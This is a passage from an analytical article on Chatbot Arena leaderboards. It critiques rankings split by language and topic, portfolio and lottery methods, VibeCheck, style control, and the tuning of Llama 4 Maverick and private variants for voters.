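Task rankings have less of this problem because their groups are large. Even mathematics, at only about 7% of queries, has around 6,000 decisive votes. Much of the apparent advantage of language over task could therefore come from group size.

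Random groups would be a good way to check this, and two of the paper's charts include them, along with groups by hour. The language rankings are sharper than those for either. But Moondra and colleagues don't state how large the random groups were. If they contained thousands of votes, their rankings would look like the overall one. A fair control would shuffle the language labels among the votes, so that each language group had a random counterpart of the same size.

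The researchers acknowledge a related problem in Italian creative writing. The software put four models in order, although voters had compared them only in two separate pairs. Voters preferred an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick to GPT-4.1 mini, and o3 to an experimental Amazon model.

Grok-4 may be another example. It ranked third overall but last of 52 for Afro-Asiatic languages, such as Arabic and Hausa. The version is dated 9 July 2025, about two weeks before the votes end, so it probably had only a few contests in those languages.

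Language can still matter, since a model trained on little Polish may well write it badly. *Context-dependent agent evaluation with orthogonal equilibrium learning* (2026) uses the same release more cautiously, keeping only 16 models and five language groups so that each pair has enough votes.

### Five rankings for everybody

Moondra and colleagues propose replacing the overall ranking with a small set of rankings, which they call a portfolio. A ranking "covers" a vote if it gives the actual winner at least a certain probability of winning, for instance 65%. Their simplest algorithm first picks the ranking that covers the most votes. It then keeps adding whichever ranking covers the most of the remaining votes, until the set covers 95% of all votes. A slower method, based on integer programming, looks for the smallest set.

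At the 65% threshold, the overall ranking covered 21% of votes, while a portfolio of five rankings covered more than 96%. The researchers infer that nearly all users belong to one of five groups whose members have similar preferences.

A portfolio covers a vote if any of its five rankings places the winner above the loser, and that ranking is chosen after the vote. Suppose five rankings put the models in random order, with large gaps between the models. Each ranking would place the winner of a given vote higher half the time. The chance that all five place the loser higher is (1/2)⁵, or 1 in 32, so together they would cover about 97% of votes. Two rankings would cover every vote if one were the exact reverse of the other. The 96% coverage is therefore no evidence that five groups exist.

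The five rankings that the simple algorithm picked came from Thai votes, Dutch votes on creativity, Japanese votes on mathematics, Arabic votes on code, and Romanian votes on queries that needed specialist knowledge. None came from English votes, although English accounts for more than half the queries. If the rankings in the portfolio represented real groups of users, one would expect at least one large English-speaking group among them. The algorithm picks rankings from small groups because their extreme scores make nearly every prediction confident, and a confident prediction is right about half the time even by chance.

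The researchers also chose portfolios of models, and report that a portfolio of six covered twice as many votes as the top six in the overall ranking. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the measure of coverage seems to have changed along with the list. Gemini 2.5 Pro comes first in two of their lists, but by itself it covers 10.6% of votes in one and 16.2% in the other.

A portfolio would be more useful if people knew in advance which of its rankings to use. One could assign each query to a ranking based on the query's language and task, fit the rankings to 80% of the votes, and test whether they predict the remaining 20% better than the overall ranking does.

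### Topic matters for ranks but less for single votes

The two studies disagree less about topics than they seem to, because they measured different things. Jung and colleagues looked at the order of the models, which small changes in score can alter. In the overall fit by Moondra and colleagues, o3 tied with Grok-4 for third place at 1,093 points. If o3 were 50 points weaker on one topic and the other models stayed the same, it would fall to 13th on that topic. Yet its chance of beating a rival with the same overall rating would fall only from 50% to 43%. Knowing the topic would therefore help very little in predicting a single vote.

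The categories also differ in breadth. Only three of the ten tags (code, mathematics and creative writing) are subjects. The code tag combines data processing, where Claude did unusually well, with web front ends and many other kinds of programming, so differences between the models on each kind can partly cancel out.

Win rates are more useful for choosing between two models than changes in rank or improvements in predicting votes. A fall of ten places could reflect a gap of 50 points or, in a crowded part of the list, much less. A 7-percentage-point difference in win rate may be worth knowing for somebody who asks hundreds of questions on one topic, even if it barely improves the prediction of any one vote.

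### Languages that prefer different models

Khalaf, Wang and colleagues (2026) used the same release in *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* to look for pairs of models where the preferred model differs by language. They kept 23 models and the four most common languages, which left 26,172 votes in English, 4,842 in Polish, 3,530 in Russian and 2,565 in Chinese.

For each pair of models, the re-analysis measures "preference reversal", the chance that two randomly chosen votes come from languages whose majorities prefer different models. For the five most disputed pairs, it was between 42% and 47%, close to the maximum of 50% that is possible if the languages fall into two camps.

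| Models compared | English votes | Polish | Russian | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude Opus 4 | 54 | 17 | 10 | 5 |
| Llama 4 Maverick and Gemma 3 | 64 | 13 | 13 | 8 |
| Mistral Medium and Llama 4 Maverick | 127 | 30 | 14 | 19 |
| o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro | 115 | 28 | 11 | 10 |

In all four rows, most English votes went to one model, while most votes in each of the other three languages went to its opponent. In the fifth pair, English and Russian majorities favoured one model, and Polish and Chinese majorities favoured the other. Each majority outside English is based on 5 to 30 votes.

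A narrow majority counts as much as a wide one in the reversal rate. If two models were equally good in every language, and each majority were a coin toss, the other three languages would all disagree with English one time in eight. The 23 models make 253 pairs, so about 32 would show this pattern by chance. Many real pairs aren't equally matched, which lowers the expected number, but finding four such pairs is not surprising.

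Pooling each model's Polish votes across all opponents allows a better comparison. If the votes were spread evenly, each model would have about 420 Polish contests and a margin of error of roughly 33 rating points. That could be enough to reveal large differences between a model's Polish and English ratings, but the 17 votes between a single pair of models are too few.

### Choosing a mixture of models

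Khalaf and colleagues use the reversals to argue for a different kind of result, called a maximal lottery. It assigns each model a probability, chosen so that a model drawn at random with these probabilities wins, on average, at least half its contests against any single rival. If one model beats all the others, it gets a probability of 100%. Suppose instead that A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 60% of the time. No ranking can represent this cycle, but a lottery can by giving each model a probability of one third.

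An ordinary maximal lottery uses the pooled votes, so, like an overall ranking, it can fail to reflect votes in a minority language. The researchers therefore propose a robust lottery, which makes the result for the worst-off group as good as possible. In an invented example, model A beats model B 60% of the time in English and 45% in Polish.

| Choice | Lowest win rate in English | Lowest win rate in Polish |
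|---|---|---|
| Always A | 50% | 45% |
| Always B | 40% | 50% |
| A two-thirds of the time, B one-third | 46.7% | 46.7% |

The mixture protects both groups from the worst outcome. But someone who knows the language of the query can do better by using A for English and B for Polish, which brings both figures to 50%. For comparing two models, the ordinary win rates by language are more useful than the lottery.

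On the Arena votes, the ordinary lottery always chose Gemini 2.5 Pro. The fully robust lottery spread its choices over Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek R1, Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Opus 4.

Unlike Moondra and colleagues, the team tested its results on held-out votes, a random 20% of the total. The robust lotteries improved the win rate in the worst-served language and slightly lowered it in the best-served one. The ordinary lottery's win rate was about 6 percentage points lower on the held-out votes than on the votes used to compute the lottery, compared with a drop of only about 2 points for the fully robust lottery. The smaller drop is some evidence that part of the difference between languages is real, but spreading the choice over several models would reduce the effect of chance even if it were not. A random split may also put votes from the same conversation in both sets.

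### Groups that no vote count can reveal

A language label at least allows researchers to compare groups. Without labels, the votes may not show whether groups exist. The example from Haghtalab and colleagues in the first section had two different populations with the same win rate for every pair of six models. The problem already appears with three models. In each population below, half the users have one order of preference and half have another:

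| Population | First half | Second half | Favourites |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a, b, c | c, b, a | a and c |
| 2 | b, a, c | c, a, b | b and c |
| 3 | a, c, b | b, c, a | a and b |

Every pair of models splits 50–50 in all three populations. A shortlist of a and c includes every user's favourite in the first population, but leaves out the favourite of half the users in each of the other two. Collecting more votes wouldn't help tell the populations apart, because every pair would still split 50–50.

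Haghtalab and colleagues prove a more general result about shortlists of k models, which they require to include any model that is the favourite of more than 1/(k + 1) of users. They construct k + 1 populations, each with a different model that is the favourite of more than this share. Even if users ranked k models at a time instead of two, the results would be the same in every population. A shortlist of k of these models leaves one out, so it fails the requirement in one population and meets it in the rest. No method can reliably tell from such results whether a shortlist meets the requirement, and one that guesses at random can't guarantee being right more than k times in k + 1.

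This limits what anyone can infer from cancelled votes. Moondra and colleagues need the language labels to argue that these votes come from groups with conflicting tastes. Even a ranking fitted only to Polish votes could hide two groups of Polish speakers with opposite tastes.

Haghtalab and colleagues propose a method in which each user makes several comparisons, the number growing roughly in proportion to the length of the shortlist. It also uses earlier answers to decide which models to show next, so nobody can run it on votes Arena has already collected.

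## When a category difference is a difference of style

Sorting votes by topic or language can show where a model wins, but not why. A model that leads on creative writing may write better stories, or its answers may just be longer and friendlier. Somebody who shares the tastes of Arena's voters can ignore the distinction, but it matters to a firm that feeds the answers into another program, or to a student who needs a correct answer more than a pleasant one. Even in mathematics, where Jung and colleagues could check the answers, voters picked the correct answer 74% of the time when only one of the two was correct.

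### VibeCheck: comparing answers instead of queries

*VibeCheck* (Dunlap, Mandal and colleagues, 2024) looks for differences between two models' answers instead of between kinds of query. It calls these differences "vibes". Each is a trait that can vary between two answers to the same query, for example from formal to friendly.

1. Show GPT-4o the answers of both models to 20 queries, five queries at a time, and ask how they differ. Merge similar suggestions until about ten traits remain.
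2. Have two cheaper models, GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3 70B, judge which answer in each pair is higher on each trait. Each judge sees every pair in both orders. If its verdict depends on the order, it counts as "no difference".
3. Drop the traits on which the judges rarely agree, and those that don't separate the two models.
4. Fit two logistic regressions to the remaining traits. One predicts which model wrote which answer, and the other predicts the vote.
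5. Collect the pairs where the first regression named the wrong model, and ask GPT-4o for differences that the existing traits miss. Then return to step 2.

The thresholds in step 3 are low. The researchers measure agreement by Cohen's kappa, which is 0 if the judges agree only as often as they would by chance and 1 if they always agree. The threshold is a kappa of 0.2, which means agreeing on 60% of pairs if each judge picks either answer half the time. A trait separates the models well enough if one model is higher on it at least 5 percentage points more often than the other, for example in 30% of pairs compared with 25%.

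Dunlap and colleagues tested whether VibeCheck finds what people would find by running it on ChatGPT's and people's answers to the same questions. In an earlier project, 200 human annotators had studied such answers and arrived at ten findings. VibeCheck's traits matched eight of them, including ChatGPT's formal tone and lack of emotion. Three of VibeCheck's ten traits were versions of one finding, that ChatGPT's answers were longer.

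VibeCheck missed that ChatGPT sometimes invented facts, and that it stayed strictly on the question while people digressed. The first omission is a serious problem for separating style from skill, because an invented fact can look just like a real one. A language model that compares two answers without checking them will therefore mostly detect differences in style. The judges made similar mistakes. In one example, GPT-4o-mini rated Llama's answer about a parabola as more accurate than GPT-4's, although Llama got the parabola's direction wrong.

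### How much of Llama 3's record its manner explains

Dunlap and colleagues used 1,678 Arena votes between Llama 3 70B and either GPT-4 or Claude 3 Opus, and held out half. Llama's answers were friendlier and funnier, with more examples and more bold type. They used "I", "we" and "you" three times as often as the other models' answers, and commented less on ethics. Voters tended to prefer humour, formatting and less talk of ethics.

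The researchers repeated the analysis for technical queries (including code) and for writing (including humanities questions and general chat). The last column shows how often someone would be right if they always picked the side that won more votes.

| Queries | Llama's win rate | Names the right model | Predicts the vote | Always backing the stronger side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 50% | 80.3% | 59.3% | 50% |
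| Technical | 44% | 68.7% | 57.3% | 56% |
| Writing | 57% | 77.2% | 62.0% | 57% |

VibeCheck's summary says that its traits predicted the vote with 61% accuracy, but in the detailed results that figure is for a fixed list of ten traits that GPT-4o wrote without seeing any answers. With 839 held-out votes, the margin of error is about 3 percentage points, so the fixed list and VibeCheck's own traits predicted votes about equally well. VibeCheck's traits were clearly better only at telling the models apart.

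The win rates by category are fairly reliable. Llama was 42 rating points behind on 693 technical queries and 49 ahead on 555 writing queries, and both gaps exceed their margins of error. These results fit the analysts' earlier results by topic, though both studies used Arena votes on the same model.

The traits explain little of the technical deficit. They predicted those votes only about 1 point better than always predicting a win for Llama's opponent, with a margin of error of 5 points. Dunlap and colleagues think that voters care more about factual accuracy on technical queries and that Llama's manner is less noticeable there. On writing queries, the traits predicted votes 5 points better than always predicting a win for Llama, which is weak evidence that manner affected the votes. But humour and warmth are also part of writing well, so Llama's lead there could reflect both style and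 skill.

A trait can also predict votes without causing them. *VibeCheck* gives the example of a detailed answer that wins because it is more accurate. One of its comparisons rules out this explanation by using only mathematics problems that both GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B had answered correctly. GPT-4o still won 76% of the contests. Its answers used more mathematical notation and a more formal tone, while Llama's tended to over-explain.

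The judges in this comparison were GPT-4o itself and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the 76% may partly reflect a model's preference for its own answers, but the design would work well with human votes.

The traits identified which model wrote these mathematics answers 97% of the time but predicted the preferred answer only 73% of the time. Always picking GPT-4o would have been right more often. When a trait appears almost only in one model's answers, no regression can show whether the judges liked the trait or something else about that model.

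Prolific, a company that recruits people for research studies, tried a similar method. A language model read people's choices and suggested traits to explain them, such as whether an answer cites named sources. When Prolific had the answers scored for these traits without revealing the choices, adding the scores made its predictions slightly worse.

### Style control

Arena's team took a more direct approach. Instead of searching for traits, LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) counted four features of each answer: its length in tokens and its numbers of headers, lists and pieces of bold text. It then added these to the Bradley–Terry model:

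P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−s)), where s = β_A − β_B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄.

Here β_A and β_B are the models' scores, each z is the difference between the two answers on one feature, and each γ measures how much voters reward that feature. The regression estimates the scores and the γs together. If two answers have the same length and formatting, every z is zero and the prediction depends only on the models' scores.

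For each feature, LMSYS divided the difference between the two answers' values by their sum, z = (a − b)/(a + b), and then normalised the result. Before normalising, a 20-token gap comes to 0.02 for answers of 500 and 520 tokens, but 0.33 for answers of 20 and 40 tokens.

Length had by far the largest coefficient, 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold text. If LMSYS normalised in the usual way, by dividing by the standard deviation, one standard deviation of extra length was worth 43 rating points, compared with 5 for lists. When LMSYS left length out, the coefficient for lists rose to 0.111, presumably because long answers contain more lists.

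The adjustment separated models that had looked equal:

| Model | Overall rank | Overall, style controlled | Rank on hard queries | Hard queries, style controlled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 3 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 11 | 4 | 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 18 | 5 | 13 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 10 | 14 | 7 |

Four of these models shared sixth place in the ordinary ranking. With style controlled, they were up to 14 places apart. On hard queries, GPT-4o-mini was two places below Claude 3.5 Sonnet before style control and ten places below it afterwards. A reader of the ordinary "hard" leaderboard could easily have mistaken GPT-4o-mini's long, well-formatted answers for skill at hard problems.

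The adjustment can also overcorrect, because style is sometimes part of quality. LMSYS gives the example of answers that reason step by step, which are longer and more likely to be correct. If voters prefer these answers because they are correct, the regression attributes part of that preference to length, and the score of a model that reasons carefully ends up too low. LMSYS therefore called its analysis observational and planned randomised trials.

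The four features also leave out much of an answer's style. Arena later added the number of emojis and the answer's tone, which Gemini 2.0 Flash labelled on a five-step scale from very negative to very positive. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time. Very negative answers also beat neutral ones, 54% of the time, probably because some users ask a chatbot to insult them for fun. These win rates aren't adjusted for which models wrote the answers, so the more cheerful models may also have been better ones. But a single coefficient for tone can be wrong for a particular category, such as one with many requests for insults.

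In August 2025, Arena found that style affected votes on its search leaderboard differently from votes on ordinary chat, and went back to the plain Bradley–Terry model as the default for search. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) describes a rival leaderboard that controls for length, formatting and loading time. Readers comparing two category rankings should therefore check whether each one controls for style, and for which features.

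### Adding style terms to a category comparison

Anyone with the votes and the answers can make the same adjustment for two models in one category.

1. Select the decisive votes between A and B on queries in the category.
2. For each vote, calculate the difference in length and formatting between A's answer and B's.
3. Fit a logistic regression that predicts a win for A from a constant and these differences. The constant times 174 is A's lead in rating points when the answers have the same style.
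4. Do the same for the other category, with its own coefficients.

Arena has published its ranking code, which includes an example of style control, so the fitting itself takes little programming.

Suppose each category has 1,000 votes. To keep the arithmetic simple, the only feature is which answer is longer, so z is +1 if A's is longer and −1 if B's is.

| | Creative writing | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
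| A's answer is longer | 800 votes, A wins 65% | 500 votes, A wins 62% |
| B's answer is longer | 200 votes, A wins 40% | 500 votes, A wins 58% |
| A's overall win rate | 60% | 60% |
| A's ordinary lead | 70 ± 22 points | 70 ± 22 points |
| A's lead at equal length | 19 ± 28 points | 71 ± 22 points |

Without the style adjustment, A is equally far ahead in both categories. But most of its lead in creative writing is associated with longer answers, and the rest could be chance. Its lead in mathematics hardly depends on length. After the adjustment, the categories differ by 52 points, with a margin of error of 35, so controlling for style can reveal a category difference as well as remove one.

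The margin of error for creative writing grew from 22 to 28 points because A's answer was the shorter one in only 200 votes. Without such votes, no regression could separate A's lead from the effect of length. Before trusting an adjusted lead, one should count the votes in which the usual difference in style was reversed.

The right lead to use depends on the reader. Someone who enjoys long stories, as these voters seem to, can expect something like the 70-point lead. An editor who always asks for 500 words should expect a lead closer to 19 points. The editor could check this estimate by asking both models for 500 words of plain text and collecting new votes on the results.

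The extra terms can also correct for biases unrelated to style. In May 2026, Arena added two such terms for votes from its one-to-one chats. One corrects for a preference for the answer on the left, and the other for an advantage for models from the same company as the model that wrote the earlier part of the conversation.

### Llama 4 Maverick: a version tuned for voters

In April 2025, Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, an open-weight model. According to The Decoder, it ranked second on Arena, and fifth with style control on. But the version voters judged was different from the one people could download.

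In a statement on 8 April, which Willison (2025) reproduces, Arena said that the version on its site, "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental", was a model Meta had customised to appeal to human voters, and that Meta "should have made it clearer". Arena published more than 2,000 of that model's contests and promised to add the released version. Meta's launch announcement, which Willison also quotes, had attributed the score of 1,417 to "an experimental chat version", but a reader could easily miss that phrase in a paragraph about the released model.

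The released version did far worse. Tech Edition's *Meta's plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings* quotes an 11 April post that ranks it 32nd. It was below GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, most of which had been out for some time. AiNews reported that Meta told TechCrunch the experimental model was a "chat optimized version" that also did well on Arena, and that the company often tries out several variants.

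The released model nonetheless ranked 15th of 101 models at its release on a capability index based on benchmarks instead of votes, according to Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick*. This suggests that tuning for conversation accounted for much of the experimental version's success on Arena.

Style control accounted for only a little of this. It moved the experimental version down three places, while the released version was 30 places lower. Either the tuning also improved the substance of the answers, or it changed parts of their style that length and formatting don't capture. Tone was probably one of them, since the experimental version also dropped when Arena controlled for tone and emojis. So a category lead that remains after ordinary style control may still be a difference of style.

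All of the experimental version's category scores, like its overall score, applied to a model that the public couldn't download. An experimental Maverick also appears in the votes from April to July 2025 that several research teams have re-analysed, so anyone using those results should check the exact version name.

Arena tightened its rules afterwards. Under the policy of April 2026, a company can have a model ranked shortly before its general release only if it confirms in writing that the two versions are identical. If they differ, Arena removes the model until it can test the public version. The rule prevents a repeat of the Maverick mix-up, but a company may still tune its public version to please voters.

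### Private tests of many variants

The experimental Maverick was one of many variants that Meta tested. Singh and colleagues counted 27 that Meta tested privately on Arena in a single month before releasing Llama 4. A company could see the scores of all its variants and publish only the best. Singh and colleagues argue that this inflates the published scores, and that a few companies, mainly Meta, Google, OpenAI and Amazon, benefited most. They recommend publishing every score and allowing each company perhaps three private variants at a time.

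Arena replied that it had published its policy on unreleased models in March 2024 and that any company could submit variants if the site had room. It said large companies tested more because they built more models. Arena also rejected the claim that private testing could add over 100 points, saying the figure came from a simulation that used an arbitrary spread of scores. It estimated that picking the best of 50 tests with 3,000 votes added about 11 points, and that the effect disappeared as new votes came in.

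An 11-point gain is small, but larger than most gaps between neighbouring models at the top of the ranking. It comes from the winner's curse described in the section on vote counts, except that here a company is choosing between variants instead of a researcher choosing between categories. The effect on category scores depends on how the company chooses. If it picks the variant with the best overall score, each category score is also about 11 points too high on average, because the lucky votes are spread over all categories.

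Picking the variant with the best creative-writing score would inflate scores more. Creative writing makes up about 12% of queries, so each variant would have about 360 creative-writing votes instead of 3,000 votes overall. Chance differences would be nearly three times as large, and the expected inflation would rise from 11 points to about 32. Claude Opus 5.5 led Muse Wonder in creative writing by roughly that much in November 2026, though there is no sign that either company chose a variant this way.

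New votes remove this kind of luck, as Arena points out, but they don't remove a real preference for a certain style. Suppose a company tests 27 variants that are equally good at mathematics but differ in tone, and releases the one voters like best. That variant's mathematics score will stay high however many new votes arrive, because voters prefer its answers. Arena regards helping companies find their best models as a benefit of private testing, but the "best" model in this example is no more likely than the others to give a reader correct answers.

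Companies can also learn voters' tastes from Arena's data. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of it, while 41 fully open-source models had together received 8.9%. In an experiment, they raised the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70%, and its win rate on Arena-Hard rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Arena objected that Arena-Hard has only 500 queries and uses a language model as its judge, so the result is weak evidence about human votes. The experiment also doesn't distinguish better answers from answers in a style the judge prefers.

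Since September 2025, Arena has marked the score of a model that it tested anonymously as "preliminary" until the model has received enough new votes after its release. In its reply to Singh and colleagues, Arena had proposed a threshold of 2,000 new votes for models with more than ten variants. That is plenty for an overall score, but only about 240 of those votes would be on creative writing, where the margin of error would still be about 44 rating points. A category lead can therefore remain uncertain after the overall score is no longer marked preliminary.
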